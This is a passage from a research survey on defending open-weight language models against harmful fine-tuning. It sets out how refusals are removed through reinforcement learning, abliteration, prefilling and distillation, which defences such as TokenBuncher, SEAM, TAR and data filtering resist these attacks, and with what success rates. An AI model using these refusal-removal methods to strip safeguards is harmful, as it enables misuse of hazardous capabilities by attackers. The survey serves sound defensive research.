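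Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, compared reinforcement learning with training by imitation, using the same computing budget for each. Reinforcement learning broke the models' refusals more effectively and caused a 25.2% smaller drop in general ability. On a test of complicated harmful tasks, models trained with reinforcement learning did 50.1% better than those trained by imitation. Feng and colleagues point out that OpenAI also used reinforcement learning when it investigated how harmful its gpt-oss models could become.

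Defences designed against imitation did little to stop this. RepNoise reduced the harmfulness score by 2.7% and CTRAP by 10.1%. Feng and colleagues' own defence, TokenBuncher, reduced it by 52.4% across three models and four reinforcement-learning methods.

TokenBuncher removes the variety in answers that reinforcement learning needs. If all four answers are refusals, they all score 0, no answer has an advantage, and the model learns nothing. Feng and colleagues therefore train the model to be almost certain of its wording when it refuses. TAR instead makes the model as uncertain as possible about hazardous text.

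TokenBuncher is also designed to make the model collapse under attack. On harmful prompts, it slightly disturbs the probabilities of words that the model would almost never choose. This lowers performance in normal use by only 0.3%. But an attacker's training has to move probability towards unlikely words, and as it does so, the disturbance grows until the model can no longer do the harmful task. In Feng and colleagues' tests, attacked models scored lower on complicated harmful tasks than they had before the attack.

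So a developer can make a model collapse under reinforcement learning, but only by preparing for that kind of training specifically. An attacker may begin with imitation and then switch to reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues suggest combining TokenBuncher with SEAM to defend against this, which adds another procedure that the developer has to anticipate.

### Removing refusals without training

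Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to train a protected model at all. They used two methods that other researchers had developed, neither of which calculates a loss or a gradient. *Abliteration* edits the weights to suppress a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. *Prefilling* leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the beginning of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

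The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SEAM and TAR applied, and three sets of harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful answer before and after abliteration.

| Prompts | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM offers almost no protection here. Wang and colleagues had reported in their own appendix that a similar edit succeeded on 98% of prompts with SEAM and 99% without it. TAR does better, although Kuo and colleagues give a second set of figures for the same search, 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. The 77% is easier to believe than the 33%, because they also report that five randomly chosen edits reached 52%.

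Prefilling was much weaker on models of this size, adding at most nine percentage points. It worked better on a smaller SEAM model with 3 billion parameters, where the two methods together reached 80%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a related argument for testing self-destructing models against attackers who manipulate prompts or internal activity instead of training the model.

### Counting the best of many attempts

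The figures in the table are higher than a single edited model would achieve. Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions of the edit and counted a prompt as successful if any version gave a harmful answer. If each version independently had a 2% chance of succeeding on each prompt, about 86% of prompts would count as successful.

An attacker can do this too, since copies of a model are easy to make, but they have to read the answers and recognize the useful ones. That could be difficult for someone who is asking because they don't understand the subject.

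Kuo and colleagues therefore also tested smaller numbers of edits. On BeaverTails, one edit chosen at random succeeded on only 4% of prompts for SEAM. One chosen by its results on a separate set of prompts succeeded on 58%, compared with 73% under best-of-many counting, so that counting exaggerates the attack on SEAM only modestly here. It matters much more for TAR, where one chosen edit succeeded on just 6%, compared with 5% without any attack.

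### Why the trap never acts

Abliteration changes the weights, but it chooses its direction from the model's internal activity, and SEAM's cosine term doesn't constrain that direction. Prefilling doesn't change the weights. In both cases the trap can work as designed and still not be triggered, much as a guard in self-checking code can keep reading clean code while the processor runs something else.

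The edited model also remains useful. One chosen edit lowered the SEAM model's MMLU score from 63.0% to 61.5%. A similar edit lowered the undefended model's score by one percentage point, so there is no sign of a collapse. The TAR model's score rose from 47.4% to 48.4%, although TAR had already lowered it by about 20 points.

Abliteration comes close to breaking the whole class of defences that leave the harmful knowledge in place and rely on the attacker's training to trigger a collapse. The attacker doesn't need to know how the trap works, and the edit takes far less computing than fine-tuning. However, these studies tested it on only one self-destructing method, SEAM, and not on CTRAP or SDD. SDD's models answer harmful prompts with unrelated text, so they might have no ordinary refusal to remove.

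### Partial remedies, and what the edit cannot add

Kuo and colleagues propose *abliteration-resistant tuning* (ART), which simulates the edit during the defender's training. In each round, it edits a copy of the model, measures how readily the copy gives harmful answers, and adjusts the original to make those answers less likely.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART reduced the success of abliteration from 99% to 65%. Adding it to SEAM reduced success from 98% to 78%, and adding it to TAR from 83% to 67%, so abliteration succeeded less often against ART alone than against ART with SEAM. ART did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded on 76.8% of prompts when ART was the only defence. Adding ART to an undefended 1-billion-parameter model also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

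Wang and colleagues got a larger improvement from a simpler change. They trained their SEAM model on 500 more varied refusals so that refusing would depend less on one internal pattern, and the edit's success rate fell from 98% to 36%. This is encouraging, but they tested the original edit, not an attacker who had adapted to the new refusals.

Both remedies leave the harmful knowledge in the model. SEAM's unlearning term makes harmful answers less likely, but the high success rates after abliteration show that the model can still produce them. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a robust defence would have to remove the knowledge instead of depending on refusals.

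Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would help against edits that suppress its refusals, because these edits add no information. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, suppressing its refusals will only make it more willing to guess. The same is true of prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. An attacker who wants a model to learn a new harmful skill still has to train something, though it doesn't have to be the protected model.

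## Does distillation into a new model avoid the collapse?

An attacker can also distill the protected model by training another model, the student, to imitate its outputs. The attacker then fine-tunes the student for harm. The protected model's parameters never change, so its trap is never triggered.

### What a student copies

The simplest kind of distillation is fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote. A richer kind uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word fragment. The student then minimizes a measure of disagreement such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

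Σ p_T ln(p_T / p_S)

where p_T is the teacher's probability for a fragment, p_S is the student's, and the sum runs over all fragments. If the teacher gives three fragments 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.39 − 0.08 − 0.11 = 0.20. It reaches zero when the student matches the teacher.

This formula does not include the teacher's parameters or how they would respond to training. For example, one weight in the two-weight model that illustrated SpecDef had a curvature of 8 million, but a student with a single weight could produce exactly the same outputs with a curvature of only 8. An attacker could therefore train the student at an ordinary learning rate.

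SEAM's trap should be hard to copy through distillation. It depends on weights at which the harmful and benign gradients oppose each other. Wang and colleagues needed special training to find such weights, and a student model that only imitates answers is unlikely to reach them by chance.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models with matching outputs can respond differently to training. The researchers trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students produced almost the same outputs as their teacher. But the student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly when fine-tuned on it, while the other learned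 it about as slowly as the teacher did. The same thing happened in arithmetic, where the missing skills were multiplication and division.

Some traps do show in the outputs, though. An SDD model answers harmful prompts with unrelated text, and TokenBuncher disturbs the probabilities of unlikely words on such prompts. A student trained on the same prompts could copy either behaviour. Distillation can also pass on backdoors, which are hidden responses set off by a trigger in the input. According to *INK* (2023), distillation can stop a teacher's backdoor from reaching the student, but a specially designed one survives because the teacher's labels carry it to the student. An attacker distilling a self-destructing model can reduce this risk by leaving harmful prompts out of the student's training data.

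### What a student misses

Lee and colleagues' results are also a problem for the attacker. The student that started from random weights didn't inherit the bilingual model's hidden ability to relearn Korean, and a student of a self-destructing model might likewise fail to acquire that model's hazardous knowledge.

They tested this more directly by using three unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilling each suppressed model into a new one with random starting weights. The new models relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed ones, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model never trained on it. In one arithmetic test, the teacher (the suppressed model being distilled) had kept 6.8% accuracy on the skills it was meant to lose, compared with 1.3% for the best teacher, and its student resisted relearning less. Distillation therefore seems to remove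 hidden knowledge most thoroughly when the teacher's outputs reveal very little of it.

How much this hinders an attacker depends on the defence. After TAR, a model scores close to chance on hazardous biology, so a student model trained on its outputs would learn little about the subject. A SEAM model still answers ordinary chemistry questions, and a student could learn chemistry from those answers. It would miss anything that appears only in the teacher's harmful answers.

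The attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning also requires harmful examples, but ten were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model already contained most of the necessary knowledge. A student model with random starting weights would have to acquire both the knowledge and the tendency to answer harmful requests from the examples. This is a minor obstacle if the attacker wants abusive messages, which take only general writing skill, but a major one for weapons, where collecting enough accurate examples may be harder than training the model.

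Starting from another open model would reduce the problem. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the student that started from the bilingual model kept its hidden Korean while imitating a teacher that had none. An ordinary open model would probably also keep its own hazardous knowledge while imitating a SEAM model, but the attacker could have used that knowledge without the SEAM model.

Abliteration also makes distillation less useful against SEAM. An attacker who can already get harmful answers by editing the protected model needs to distill it into a student only if they want to train the student further.

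### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The argument that a student copies only its teacher's outputs may not hold if the two models share their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues found a teacher with a preference for a certain animal can pass it to a student through data that never mentions the animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. They theorized that when the models start from the same weights, imitating the teacher on any data moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. If so, a student might pick up a trap that the outputs don't show.

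Tang and colleagues tested whether this requires shared starting weights. Their teachers wrote sequences of numbers, which the researchers filtered and then used to train students. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every student in a control group, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students. The first four rows are for versions of a model called Pythia, and the last pairs Pythia with OLMo, which has a different design.

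| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is much weaker without them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when fine-tuning updates all the student's parameters, but Tang and colleagues still found it when they fully fine-tuned Pythia.

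An animal preference may be a poor model for a trap because it slightly changes the teacher's outputs, even when the subject is numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia, these kept 40–92% of the effect, so the frequencies carried much of the preference. A trap made of two opposed gradients need not change the outputs in this way, so it would have to reach the student through the pull on its parameters that Cloud and colleagues describe.

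That pull gives the attacker a reason not to start the student from the protected model or a close relative. If the student starts from unrelated weights, subliminal learning gives little reason to expect the trap to survive.

### The experiment nobody has run

No one seems to have published a test of distilling a self-destructing model and then fine-tuning the student for harm. The closest work concerns attackers who keep the protected model. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) examines attackers who use different data, change the fine-tuning setup or modify the released model before training. In some cases, the protected model relearned the blocked ability at least as quickly as an unprotected one. These results show that some of these defences are fragile, but not what a student would inherit.

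A direct test would be to distil a SEAM model and the undefended model it came from into identical students, using the same harmless prompts, and then run the standard harmful fine-tuning attacks on both students. If only the SEAM model's student collapsed, it must have inherited the trap. If neither collapsed, distillation would have avoided it.

The students' general scores before the attack would show how much ability they had lost in distillation. The researchers would also need to test whether the harmful answers were competent, because a student with no hazardous knowledge might comply with every request but get the details wrong. Questions about hazardous subjects would test this better than a measure of willingness to comply.

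The new model's starting weights also matter. Random weights would show most clearly whether it inherits the collapse, while an existing open model would be closer to what an attacker could afford. If the researchers start from an open model, they should also fine-tune a copy of it for harm without distilling anything into it. If that copy did as well as the distilled model, the protected model would have contributed nothing.

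### Defences for models behind an interface

Most research on preventing distillation is about companies that sell access to a model through an API and don't want competitors to copy it. The company controls what it sends back, so it can alter the answers.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine defences of this kind. The student learned from a larger model's answers to 10,000 prompts, and Jiang tested it on mathematics, programming and conversation. Paraphrasing the answers had almost no effect. Replacing 30% of them with deliberately wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but left its mathematics and programming scores about the same. Only removing the reasoning from the answers made a large difference, cutting the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%. It also cut the accuracy of the answers customers received from 78.4% to 12.6%,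 which few companies would accept.

The student was already a capable open model, and Jiang's main results don't include its scores before distillation, so it's hard to say how much it learned from the teacher. Other researchers have had more success. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting a teacher's reasoning after it was generated made even capable students worse, while telling the teacher to write obscurely had hardly any effect.

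*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) alters the teacher's choice of words as it writes. The defender doesn't know which student the attacker will use, so the defender picks words that should harm a stand-in student and hopes they will harm the real one too. SEAM and TAR rely on a similar assumption about the attacker's environment.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that the apparent success of this defence depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. In the range they studied, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% while reducing the teacher's by 20%. But it also tended to make the teacher's output repetitive, and deleting the repeated passages before training recovered a significant part of the student's lost accuracy. They propose that researchers state three limits on the attacker: how many queries they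 can make, how many different prompts they have, and what the interface accepts and returns.

Students can also recover through further training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with a student of the undefended teacher. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but it also left the teacher performing very badly. A test of a self-destructing model's student should therefore include further training, since a student that performs poorly at first may still be a good starting point.

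### What changes when the attacker has the weights

A weight holder can use all these techniques with fewer restrictions. The table applies Libon and colleagues' three limits to both kinds of attacker.

| Limit | Customer of an API | Weight holder |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Depends on price, rate limits and monitoring | Depends only on the attacker's own computing |
| Prompts | The attacker has to find or write them | The attacker has to find or write them |
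| Interface | Text, often with only a summary of the reasoning | Full reasoning, all probabilities and internal activity |

Any defence that runs outside the model's weights also fails against someone who holds the weights, because they run the software that chooses the words. They can skip antidistillation sampling as easily as Stable Diffusion's users deleted its filter. *Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits* derives a minimum error for any student that trains on deliberately obscured probabilities. This guarantee is for proprietary models, and it would give little protection against someone who could turn off the obscuring step and get the original probabilities.

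A defence for open models has to be part of the weights. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* (Dionicio, Elahi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that an attacker can distil an unmodifiable model into one they can modify. It proposes training the teacher so that the ranking of its less likely outputs becomes uninformative.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at 90%, "Lyon" at 4% and "banana" at almost zero. A student model trained on these probabilities learns that "Lyon" is a more sensible mistake than "banana". A scrambled teacher would still put "Paris" first, so its users would get the right answer, but it might rank "banana" above "Lyon".

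Dionicio and colleagues report that student models distilled from a scrambled teacher did worse than models trained with label smoothing, an ordinary technique that gives every wrong answer a small, equal share of the probability. The teacher's probabilities therefore hurt the student's performance. This would remove much of the advantage that someone with the weights has over an API customer.

But a teacher with scrambled probabilities must still write good text to remain useful, and an attacker could train the student on that text instead. Jiang's students were trained without any probabilities. Scrambling might therefore make distillation less efficient without preventing it. A developer would also have to check that scrambling didn't interfere with a self-destructing model's trap.

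A developer who can't prevent distillation may still be able to detect it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) identifies a student model's teacher from patterns in the student's grammar, which remained detectable after further training. This could help trace a harmful model's origins, but only after someone has made it.

### What a student costs

Distilling into a model with random weights means training it from scratch, which is expensive even though the teacher's probabilities make it more efficient. Lee and colleagues' strongest method, which starts from a heavily damaged copy of the teacher instead of purely random weights, used 60–80% of the computing needed to retrain a model on filtered data. An attacker with a budget that large is outside the threat models of most self-destructing defences.

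A less damaged copy takes less training to repair. Lee and colleagues mixed random noise into the weights and found that more noise removed more of the hidden knowledge but required more training afterwards. Nobody has measured how much noise would remove a trap such as SEAM's. If a little were enough, the attack could take fairly little compute, although the repair training would start near the trap.

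Quality also suffers when there is little training data. Lee and colleagues repaired a lightly damaged 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma-2-2B, with 0.015% as much data as its original training set, and its MMLU score ended up 4.88% lower on average. They suspect that they trained it too little. They expect developers to do better with the original data and more computing power, but an attacker usually has neither.

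Using another open model as the student needs far less training data. Jiang's 10,000 answers were each at most 4,096 word fragments long, so they totaled at most about 41 million fragments. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model needed 2 billion, almost 50 times as many, even though it was about a seventieth of the size of Jiang's student. Jiang also trained only a LoRA adapter.

This student needs little further training because someone else has already trained its general abilities, but that also limits what distillation can add. Suppose a protected model scores 80% on a chemistry exam and the best unprotected open model scores 75%. An attacker could distil the protected model into the unprotected one and gain perhaps a few points, but most attackers would skip distillation and fine-tune the unprotected model for harm directly.

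Distillation becomes attractive to an attacker when the protected model is much better than every unprotected one, which is also when protecting it matters most. A student trained with little compute would then probably close only part of the gap. Reinforcement learning could improve the student further. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning generally beat either alone, but they describe reinforcement learning as the most compute-intensive stage of training after pretraining.

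Distillation meets some of the conditions for a class-wide break better than others. The attacker doesn't need to know how the trap works, and the same procedure should work on any model that produces useful outputs. But it may not preserve what the attacker values at a reasonable price. That depends on how far ahead the protected model is and how much the attacker can learn from its outputs.

### Why threat models leave distillation out

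Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or distil the protected one. Their main text doesn't explain why, but grouping the two suggests that they see both as limited by money. That is reasonable if the student starts from random weights, but less convincing if it starts as a capable open model, because training it can then cost very little.

They certainly knew about the problem. Three of them had worked on the scrambling paper with Elahi, and their discussion section lists distillation as a vulnerability their work does not address. They study how quickly gradient descent can change the released model, whereas a distilled student is a different model with its own weights and curvature.

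SpecDef would offer little resistance to distillation because it leaves the model's outputs almost unchanged. A student model could learn as much from them as from the original model's outputs. The student would lack hazardous knowledge only if the developer had first suppressed it by another method, as Rosati and colleagues did in their main biology tests.

The exclusion leaves unproved how much computing it takes to defeat these defences. Rosati and colleagues calculate how much larger a model must become to undo the high curvature by rewriting its weights, but an attacker can choose whichever method needs the least computing. If distillation into an existing open model needs less than fine-tuning an enlarged one, increasing the computing needed for rewriting gives the developer no extra protection. Comparing the two would require measuring the resulting models' quality as well as the computing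 used, since rewriting keeps all of the protected model's abilities and distillation may not.

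## Can a defence be repaired once its assumption is known to be false?

Researchers published a way to detect the memory split in the same year as the attack. Later repairs to self-checking code built on the same idea, but each needed a new assumption.

### Testing memory instead of trusting it

The memory split sends a program's writes to the same clean copy as its reads. *Strengthening Software Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code* (Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger, 2005) uses this to detect the split. For example, a program overwrites an instruction that sets a counter to 1 with one that sets it to 2, runs the code at that location and checks the counter. The counter shows 2 on an ordinary computer. On the attacker's computer it shows 1, because the new instruction goes to the clean copy while the processor runs the old one from the altered copy.

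Giffin and colleagues' test writes to its own code and depends on what the processor does next, unlike a guard that only reads code. It therefore checks whether reading address x as data, D(x), and fetching it as an instruction, I(x), still give the same value. The test added less than a microsecond to each checksum on the three processor families they tried.

To pass the test, an attacker has to make the program's writes take effect in both copies. Giffin and colleagues concluded that this would take specialized hardware or an emulator that interprets the program's instructions one at a time. An emulator brings back the slowdown that the memory split avoided, but this matters little to an attacker who only wants to study the program and find its guards. Giffin and colleagues therefore claimed only that their defence resists attacks that use neither specialized hardware nor such an emulator.

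### A checksum that rewrites itself

Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, build the test into the checksum. Each step combines the next piece of code with a running total, and the result determines which operation the following step uses. The routine then overwrites its own instruction with that operation.

A simplified version switches between adding and subtracting whenever the total is even. With the instructions 12, 40 and 7 from the earlier examples, it adds 12, switches, subtracts 40 to get −28, switches back and adds 7, which gives −21. Under a memory split, the switches don't change the copy of the code that the processor runs, so the routine adds all three numbers and gets 59.

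An attacker who controls the operating system can intercept each write and repeat it in the other copy. This gives the right total, but every interception takes time, so Morse and Kozsik also have the program time its own checks.

Morse and Kozsik's basic self-rewriting routine was too slow for a time limit to exclude imitations. A processor prepares instructions in advance and has to discard that work when they change, so an ordinary program that imitated the calculation without rewriting anything ran about eight times faster. They then spread the routine over two pages of memory, with each page rewriting the other. This version checked 32.5 kilobytes of code in about 0.18 milliseconds, while their closest imitation took about 16.3 milliseconds. They wrote the imitation themselves and acknowledge that it is hard to prove that nobody could write a faster one.

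The paper also lists the defence's assumptions, which the designers of the 1990s and 2000s had left unstated. The first is that instruction fetches and data reads access the same memory, which is D(x) = I(x) again. Others are that the clock gives the true time and that any change to the code changes the checksum. If all the assumptions hold, running altered code eventually sets off an alarm, though some of that code may run first. Morse and Kozsik checked the proof of this by computer, and also proved that if any one assumption is dropped, some attacker can defeat the defence. The proofs apply to a model of a computer, not to real hardware.

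Only an attacker who controls the operating system can split memory or falsify the processor's cycle counter. Such an attacker could also replay timings recorded from an honest run. Morse and Kozsik offer no guarantee against this attacker unless the program has an outside clock, even though self-checking code was supposed to withstand a hostile host of this kind.

An outside clock also has to be precise. If its readings vary by up to j and its smallest unit is r, the program can reliably detect a slowdown of at least j + 2r. With a variation of 20 milliseconds and a unit of 1 millisecond, that threshold is 22 milliseconds, but a single imitated check adds only about 16. Ten imitated checks timed together would add an easily detected 160 milliseconds or so, but the program would depend on a connection to the clock.

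### Moving the judgement to a trusted verifier

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) moves both the timing and the decision to accept or reject out of the program under test and into a separate verifier. It is designed to run code safely on a graphics processor (GPU) in a computer with a hostile operating system. The verifier runs in an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor designed to stop the operating system from reading or changing what is inside. The verifier sends the GPU an unpredictable number, and the GPU uses it to compute a checksum of its own checking code. The verifier accepts the result only if it is correct and arrives on time.

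The checksum keeps the whole GPU busy, so any extra work delays it. In the main test it took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the time limit at 0.4964 seconds. They then added one no-op instruction to a loop that runs 100,000 times. The fastest altered run took 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds over the limit, so the verifier would have caught it.

That version of the checksum did not rewrite its own code, which Ivanov and colleagues need it to do to catch an attacker who runs one copy of the code and computes the checksum over another. A version with rewriting used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, so an attacker could use the rest for hidden work. Another used all of it, but the verifier needed between 8 and 39 minutes to calculate the expected answer, depending on the processor.

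In place of the assumption about memory, SAGE assumes that the verifier knows the exact GPU model and its clock speed, that nobody has a faster way to compute the checksum, and that the enclave and the GPU's driver are trustworthy. An attacker might be able to make some of these assumptions false. If the GPU ran 1% faster than the verifier expected, the altered checksum would finish in about 0.493 seconds, well within the limit. The repair is still an improvement, because the attacker now has to beat a verifier they don't control.

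### Why a weight file can't run the test

A self-destructing model can't run a test like Giffin and colleagues', in which a program overwrites one of its own instructions and reacts to what happens. A weight file is data and does nothing until someone's software uses it, so the model has no clock and can't change one of its parameters, check whether the optimizer moves it as expected, and react.

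The developer therefore has to build every response into the model's weights in advance, and the attacker can copy, edit and rescale those weights before training starts. This means the developer can repair the defence only by preparing for more kinds of attack or by relying on something other than how the attacker trains.

### Simulating more attackers

The most direct repair is to add each successful attack to the simulations, and this sometimes works. TAR became much more resistant to one two-phase attack after its designers simulated it, and Kuo and colleagues' remedy for abliteration made that attack less successful but did not prevent it.

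There are many possible attacks, though. Hossain and colleagues describe attackers who train on openly harmful examples, hide a few of them among harmless ones, or disguise them to get past a company's filters. Others disturb the model's internal activity directly. Ordinary training on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. An attacker can combine these methods with each other and with any optimizer, learning rate or rewriting of the weights.

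A developer doesn't need to simulate every combination, because attacks with similar effects on the parameters may fail for the same reason. But some ordinary kinds of training have different effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful text, both alone and combined with training against simulated disturbances of the model's internal activity. Both versions quickly lost their protection when the researchers fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats.

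Each simulation also adds to the computation needed to prepare the model. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was computationally intensive and delicate. The new assumption is that every worthwhile attack resembles at least one on the developer's list. This is weaker than assuming that the attacker will follow one particular gradient, but the attacker still chooses last and can usually read the list in the published paper.

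### Making attacks expensive

A defence that can't stop everyone might still stop people with little skill or money. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a security regime, where someone is deliberately attacking the model. Slowing training is useful in the safety regime. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents isn't trying to remove the refusals, so it won't look for a way around the slowdown. A developer may also want to show that it took reasonable precautions, which could reduce its legal liability.

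Deliberate attackers are harder to discourage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run a few thousand more. Their own longest attacks took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for each GPU. A defence that multiplied the number of steps by ten would have little effect on an attacker's budget unless each step was also expensive.

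An even bigger problem is that only one person has to succeed. Unlike a program altered for the memory split, a fine-tuned model runs on any computer that could run the original, and a skilled attacker can put it online for people who couldn't have made it themselves. Making the attack harder therefore works against unskilled attackers only if nobody with more skill shares a fine-tuned model.

The delay could still be useful, as it was to the software sellers in Chang and Atallah's paper. But delaying the misuse of a model helps its developer only if something else improves in the meantime, such as the screening of orders for dangerous materials.

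### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

For their own defence, which has no trap, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the material used in a final stage. A milder one ran a small classifier on the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classed as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

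The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general ability. The researchers then fine-tuned them on text related to biological threats, using up to 305 million word fragments. The filtered models recovered the missing knowledge far more slowly than models with circuit breaking, and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over such methods. Training on encyclopedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, didn't restore the knowledge at all.

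The likely reason is that the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge instead of uncovering it. *Deep Ignorance* replaces an assumption about how the attacker trains with the assumption that the attacker lacks the data. The new assumption is sturdier because an attacker can't get accurate documents about weapons by changing a setting in their training software. The fairly harmless dataset that the researchers used for the attack had cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous data to be harder to obtain, but say that nobody yet understands how much of it an attacker would need.

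The assumption fails when the attacker already has the right document. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents. They note that a model adds less in such cases, because someone who can find the text can read it unaided.

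Filtering also does little to prevent harms that require no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to obey. A developer who wants to prevent abusive messages would still need another defence.

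### How much protection filtering gives

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that attackers can make filtered models learn faster than *Deep Ignorance* suggests. Rescaling the weights without changing the models' answers could erase or reverse the filtered model's advantage. The researchers treat this as a reason not to certify filtering as safe, rather than a reason not to use it. Their retraining attacks lasted only 293 steps, so the results are weaker evidence about the much longer attacks in *Deep Ignorance*.

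Adding a second layer of defence during pretraining may help. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. The table shows how much medical text, in millions of word fragments, an attacker needed for each model to match the unfiltered model's loss on such text.

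| Parameters (millions) | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

Applying RMU after pretraining instead raised the largest model's requirement by only about half. Suppression had little effect on the model's general loss, but it did somewhat more harm to performance on biology, the most closely related subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

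The trend is encouraging because larger models are more dangerous. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also reports that recovery becomes harder as models grow, in this case for models trained on protein sequences that exclude those of viruses. But 2.09 million fragments is very little text, less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. If an attacker can collect that much accurate material, the twentyfold increase won't stop them. Predicting medical text well is easier than answering medical questions correctly, and the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones on such questions at the end of the longest attacks.

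Neither method can repair a model that already exists, because both require a new pretraining run. The developer must also decide beforehand which knowledge is dangerous, and honest researchers in that field can't get it from the model either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists both training-data filtering and resistance to tampering as unsolved problems.

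### Giving up unrestricted possession

A developer can avoid some of this loss by giving different users different models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. This assumes the company can tell whom to trust and can keep the capable model's weights from leaking.

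Hardware attestation is meant to let a developer keep control of a model after it has left the developer's computers. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a chip that proves it is running approved software, which it does by signing a message with a secret its manufacturer built in. The approved software can answer questions, and perhaps allow some kinds of fine-tuning, but it never gives the user the decrypted weights. An attacker then can't choose the optimizer, rewrite the parameters or suppress the refusals.

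The new assumption is that someone who owns the chip can't extract its secret or read the decrypted weights from its memory. Ivanov and colleagues cite past extractions as a reason not to rely on hardware secrets, although their own verifier depends on SGX. They also mention that Intel has deprecated SGX and that this kind of protection took over a decade to become widely usable on ordinary processors. A single failure could be permanent, because anyone who has copied the decrypted weights can share them like any other file.

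Cryptography can keep the weights secret without relying on a trusted chip. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight of 3. The developer splits the weight into 10 and −7, keeps the 10 and gives the user the −7. For an input of 2, the developer calculates 20 and the user calculates −14, which add up to the right answer, 6. The user can't learn anything about the weight from the −7 alone. But the user needs the developer's help with every answer, and the other operations in a neural network require a lot of extra communication, which makes the method slow.

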